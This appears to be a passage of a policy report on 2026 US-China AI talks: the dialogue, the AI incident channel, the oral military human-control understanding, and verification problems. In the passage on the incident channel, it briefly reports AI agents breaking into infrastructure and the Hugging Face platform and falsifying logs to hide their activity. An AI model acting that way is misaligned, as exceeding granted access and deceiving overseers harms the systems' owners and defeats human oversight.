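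Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and both governments published the results when it ended. The wording below comes from *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* (The Straits Times) and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-US AI Dialogue" |
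| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Channel | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

Trump used "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, not only for systems far more capable than people. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term, but Beijing's text kept "AI". The difference has no practical effect on the channel, but it is a small reason for caution about American accounts of what Xi has accepted.

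Neither government defined an incident or said what one side would have to tell the other. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked in The Straits Times whether "incident" covered a stolen model, a break-in that used AI, or a market crash, and who would staff the channel on each side.

### What the channel would have to do

Several specialists told VOA how they would fill in the missing details. Paul Triolo said one likely trigger would be an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks using AI, and wanted both presidents to hear quickly about anything that affected nuclear command.

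Triolo also pointed out that a government can only pass on what it knows. Both countries would first need rules requiring their AI companies to report serious incidents, and then a shared threshold for telling the other side. That would create a verification problem, which the vague wording of the September texts avoids. Once the two sides had agreed that certain incidents must be reported, Washington could not easily tell whether silence from Beijing meant that no incident had happened, that a company had hidden one, or that the government had.

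The channel's most urgent use would be to show that an attack was accidental. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, described AI agents from one country getting into sensitive infrastructure in the other. He thought it was unclear how either government could assure the other that this was not deliberate.

A phone call alone would do little, because a government that had ordered the intrusion would deny it too. If American officials thought there was a 20% chance that the intrusion was deliberate, a denial would leave their estimate at 20%. If China also handed over computer logs, which an innocent government could always produce and a guilty one could fake convincingly only a quarter of the time, the estimate would fall to about 6%.

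The logs would reveal something about the system that produced them, and Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. An innocent government could also unknowingly supply false logs. VOA reports that the nearly 700 agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 tried to hide what they were doing by falsifying logs.

These problems would make the channel less useful, but they gave neither government much reason to refuse it, because a country is no worse off for receiving a message it doubts.

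### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The following day Bessent announced in an interview with CNBC that they had reached an understanding about military AI. He described it in more than one way:

- Humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

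The quotations appear in Frudd (2026), *Bessent*, and a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. They describe different promises. "Any military decisions" would include a drone's choice of target, but if the promise covers only the launch of a major operation, an officer could approve the start and leave the rest to software.

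Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention military decisions. According to Global Times (2026), Xi said that the two countries should work together to guard against the risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". He had used similar words in July. Xinhua's account does not present this as an agreement.

According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the understanding did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. The White House did not answer a request for comment from The Epoch Times, for which Frudd wrote.

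Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails". *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (張, 2026) reports that he told NBC they both thought some minimal limits would be good. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions.

So the military understanding rests on Bessent's word. Xi may have made his usual point about human control, Trump may have agreed, and Bessent may have later described the exchange as a pledge. Or the two presidents may have reached an agreement on military decisions that one side preferred not to write down. Either way, the result is weaker than the Lima statement, which covered only one decision but which both governments published in nearly the same words.

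A country could gain by breaking a strict version of the promise. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its opponents. He also warned that, without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. An outside observer cannot tell whether an officer weighed a recommendation or approved it automatically.

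That should make the promise hard to accept without verification if both sides interpreted it strictly. But the loose wording removes most of this difficulty, because a single officer's approval could count as involvement. The promise also meant little change for the United States, where a Pentagon directive revised in 2023 already required weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

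### Whether the dialogue met and the channel works

The governments had promised another session of the AI dialogue in November. 聯合新聞網, a Taiwanese news site, reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that preparations were under way within the trade mechanism and that the session was due on 27 November. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri, the law professor who criticised the "Regulation Sacrifice", referred in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) to the session as still to come.

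Neither government appears to have published an account of a meeting on 27 November, and the date comes from only one report. Trump and Xi did talk about AI in Shenzhen, but that conversation was not the working session their governments had promised. Until either government confirms that session, it is unclear whether it took place.

The same goes for the incident channel. Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides had agreed to establish it. Neither seems to have announced since then whether it is running, who staffs it, or whether anyone has tested it. It may be in use even so, since governments might well keep real messages secret. But either side could refuse to answer. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after an American fighter had shot down a Chinese balloon.

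In a speech covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent also expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Such an exchange would help prepare for a limit, since two countries must agree on a test before they can promise to hold back a model that fails it. Abiri's Caixin article similarly proposes that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

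American secrecy would restrict the exchange. Asia Society explains that an executive order of June 2026 required security agencies to measure the hacking abilities of new models against a classified benchmark. Officials reportedly also told the government's main testing centre to stop publishing its evaluations while the order took effect. American delegates could tell Beijing about their general approach, but probably not about the tests that mattered most to them. Asia Society considers nuclear, chemical and biological misuse a more promising subject, because neither country wants knowledge of such weapons to spread and China's AI safety framework lists the same dangers.

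### Why agreement stopped and started again

Agreements became more frequent again in 2026, but their texts were weaker. In 2023 and 2024 the two governments signed a common declaration, co-sponsored each other's resolutions and published matching statements. In 2026 one side announced the dialogue, the two sides gave it different names, and the military understanding was oral.

The bilateral US–China measures are the best test of what changed, since a government can join a large multilateral text without thinking much about its rival.

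| | November 2023 to November 2024 | December 2024 to April 2026 | May to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New bilateral measures on AI | Geneva talks, nuclear statement | None | Dialogue, incident channel, military understanding |
| Working verification system | None | None | None |
| American language | Competition that requires diplomacy | A race to win | A race to win |
| American chip controls | In force | In force, with some loosening | In force, tightened in November |
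| Trade | Disputes, but no trade war | Trade war, then a truce | Truce |
| Meetings between the two presidents | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| AI developments that alarmed officials | None on the later scale | Mythos, in the last month | Break-ins by AI agents |

The difficulty of verification would not prevent measures that need no checking, so it does not explain why they disappeared at the end of 2024 and returned in May 2026.

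The framing explanation accounts for the gap better than for the recovery. It predicts that channels will return when race talk softens, but race talk did not soften. Trump told the reporters who heard about his "joint guardrails" that "whoever wins SI wins". Bessent said in his CNBC interview that the United States was obviously ahead and "must stay ahead". He saw no conflict between this and the military understanding, which in his view had "nothing to do with competition".

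The chip controls also remained in place. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. Two Chinese ministries objected, but Xi still called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety. In Geneva, by contrast, Chinese officials had used a discussion of AI risks to complain about chips. Bessent said that Chinese companies were by now ordering few of Nvidia's H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, which might have made the controls less pressing. But he had an interest in saying so, and the ministries' objections suggest that Beijing still cared about the controls.

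Trump was "remarkably warm" to Xi in September, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), but he still described AI as a race. Defenders of the framing explanation could point to this warmth as a change in tone. But if it was enough to bring the channels back, race talk was never much of an obstacle to them.

### What changed in Washington

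Beijing had seemed open to a hotline and more talks under Biden, so the change was mostly on the American side. Alarm over Mythos is the most likely reason for the timing of the May dialogue. The break-ins by AI agents came later, but they probably influenced the September channel. Bessent linked the proposed hotline to agents that get out of control, according to 星島日報's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026).

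Trump may have been more willing to approve talks because he believed the United States was ahead. Chan told The Straits Times that this belief "gives him more leeway" to do so. David Sacks's estimate of the American lead had also grown by about three months in the year to June 2026, though his figures were one adviser's rough guesses. But the administration had also thought the United States was ahead in 2025, when it let the dialogue lapse, so confidence could have made talks acceptable to Trump without giving him a reason to hold them.

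The trade truce's role is harder to assess. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) announced a trade deal after Trump and Xi met in South Korea that autumn, about six months before the AI dialogue. The truce alone was evidently not enough to restart talks on AI. It may still have been necessary, since the Treasury would probably not have run an AI dialogue inside a trade mechanism during a trade war. That arrangement also makes the dialogue fragile. In September the two presidents extended the truce by only two months.

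All five bilateral measures came out of meetings between the presidents, and only the meeting in South Korea produced none. Part of this is routine, because governments save announcements for summits. Frequent meetings also put pressure on officials to have something to announce, and a channel that restricts nobody is one of the easiest things to agree on. With three meetings in 2026 and a fourth expected in December, officials had more occasions to reach agreements than in the previous two years combined. But Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the new working groups and crisis mechanisms looked like an attempt to make stability last beyond the leaders' personal relationship.

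Three periods are too few to separate the effects of several conditions that changed at once. The record does show that the governments could stop and restart these measures without any change in their ability to check on each other.

### Limits stayed off the table

None of the seven measures stopped either country from building an AI system. This is the expected result if the difficulty of verification prevented stricter agreements, but also if either government did not want limits.

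American leaders' statements while making these agreements suggest unwillingness more than difficulty with verification. The Straits Times reported that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November Bessent argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories "to continue at the frontier". These concerns were not about cheating, so an inspection system would not resolve them.

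Trump came closest to accepting a limit after Shenzhen, when he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together. He also said he would not accept rules that were "going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", Frudd reports, and in Shenzhen he had rejected "any form of globalist regulation". A modest rule might be consistent with all three statements, but a cap low enough to slow the leading companies would not be.

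Chris McGuire thought the September results might already be close to the most that US–China relations would allow. Chan called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". In the remarks that VOA and The Straits Times quote, both men talk about competition between the two countries, and neither mentions inspections.

On the same trip, Trump was pursuing limits on nuclear weapons, which are easier to verify. He said that Xi agreed with the idea. 聯合新聞網's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識* reported him saying that the difficulty was getting anyone with 4,000 nuclear weapons to say he was willing to give up half of them.
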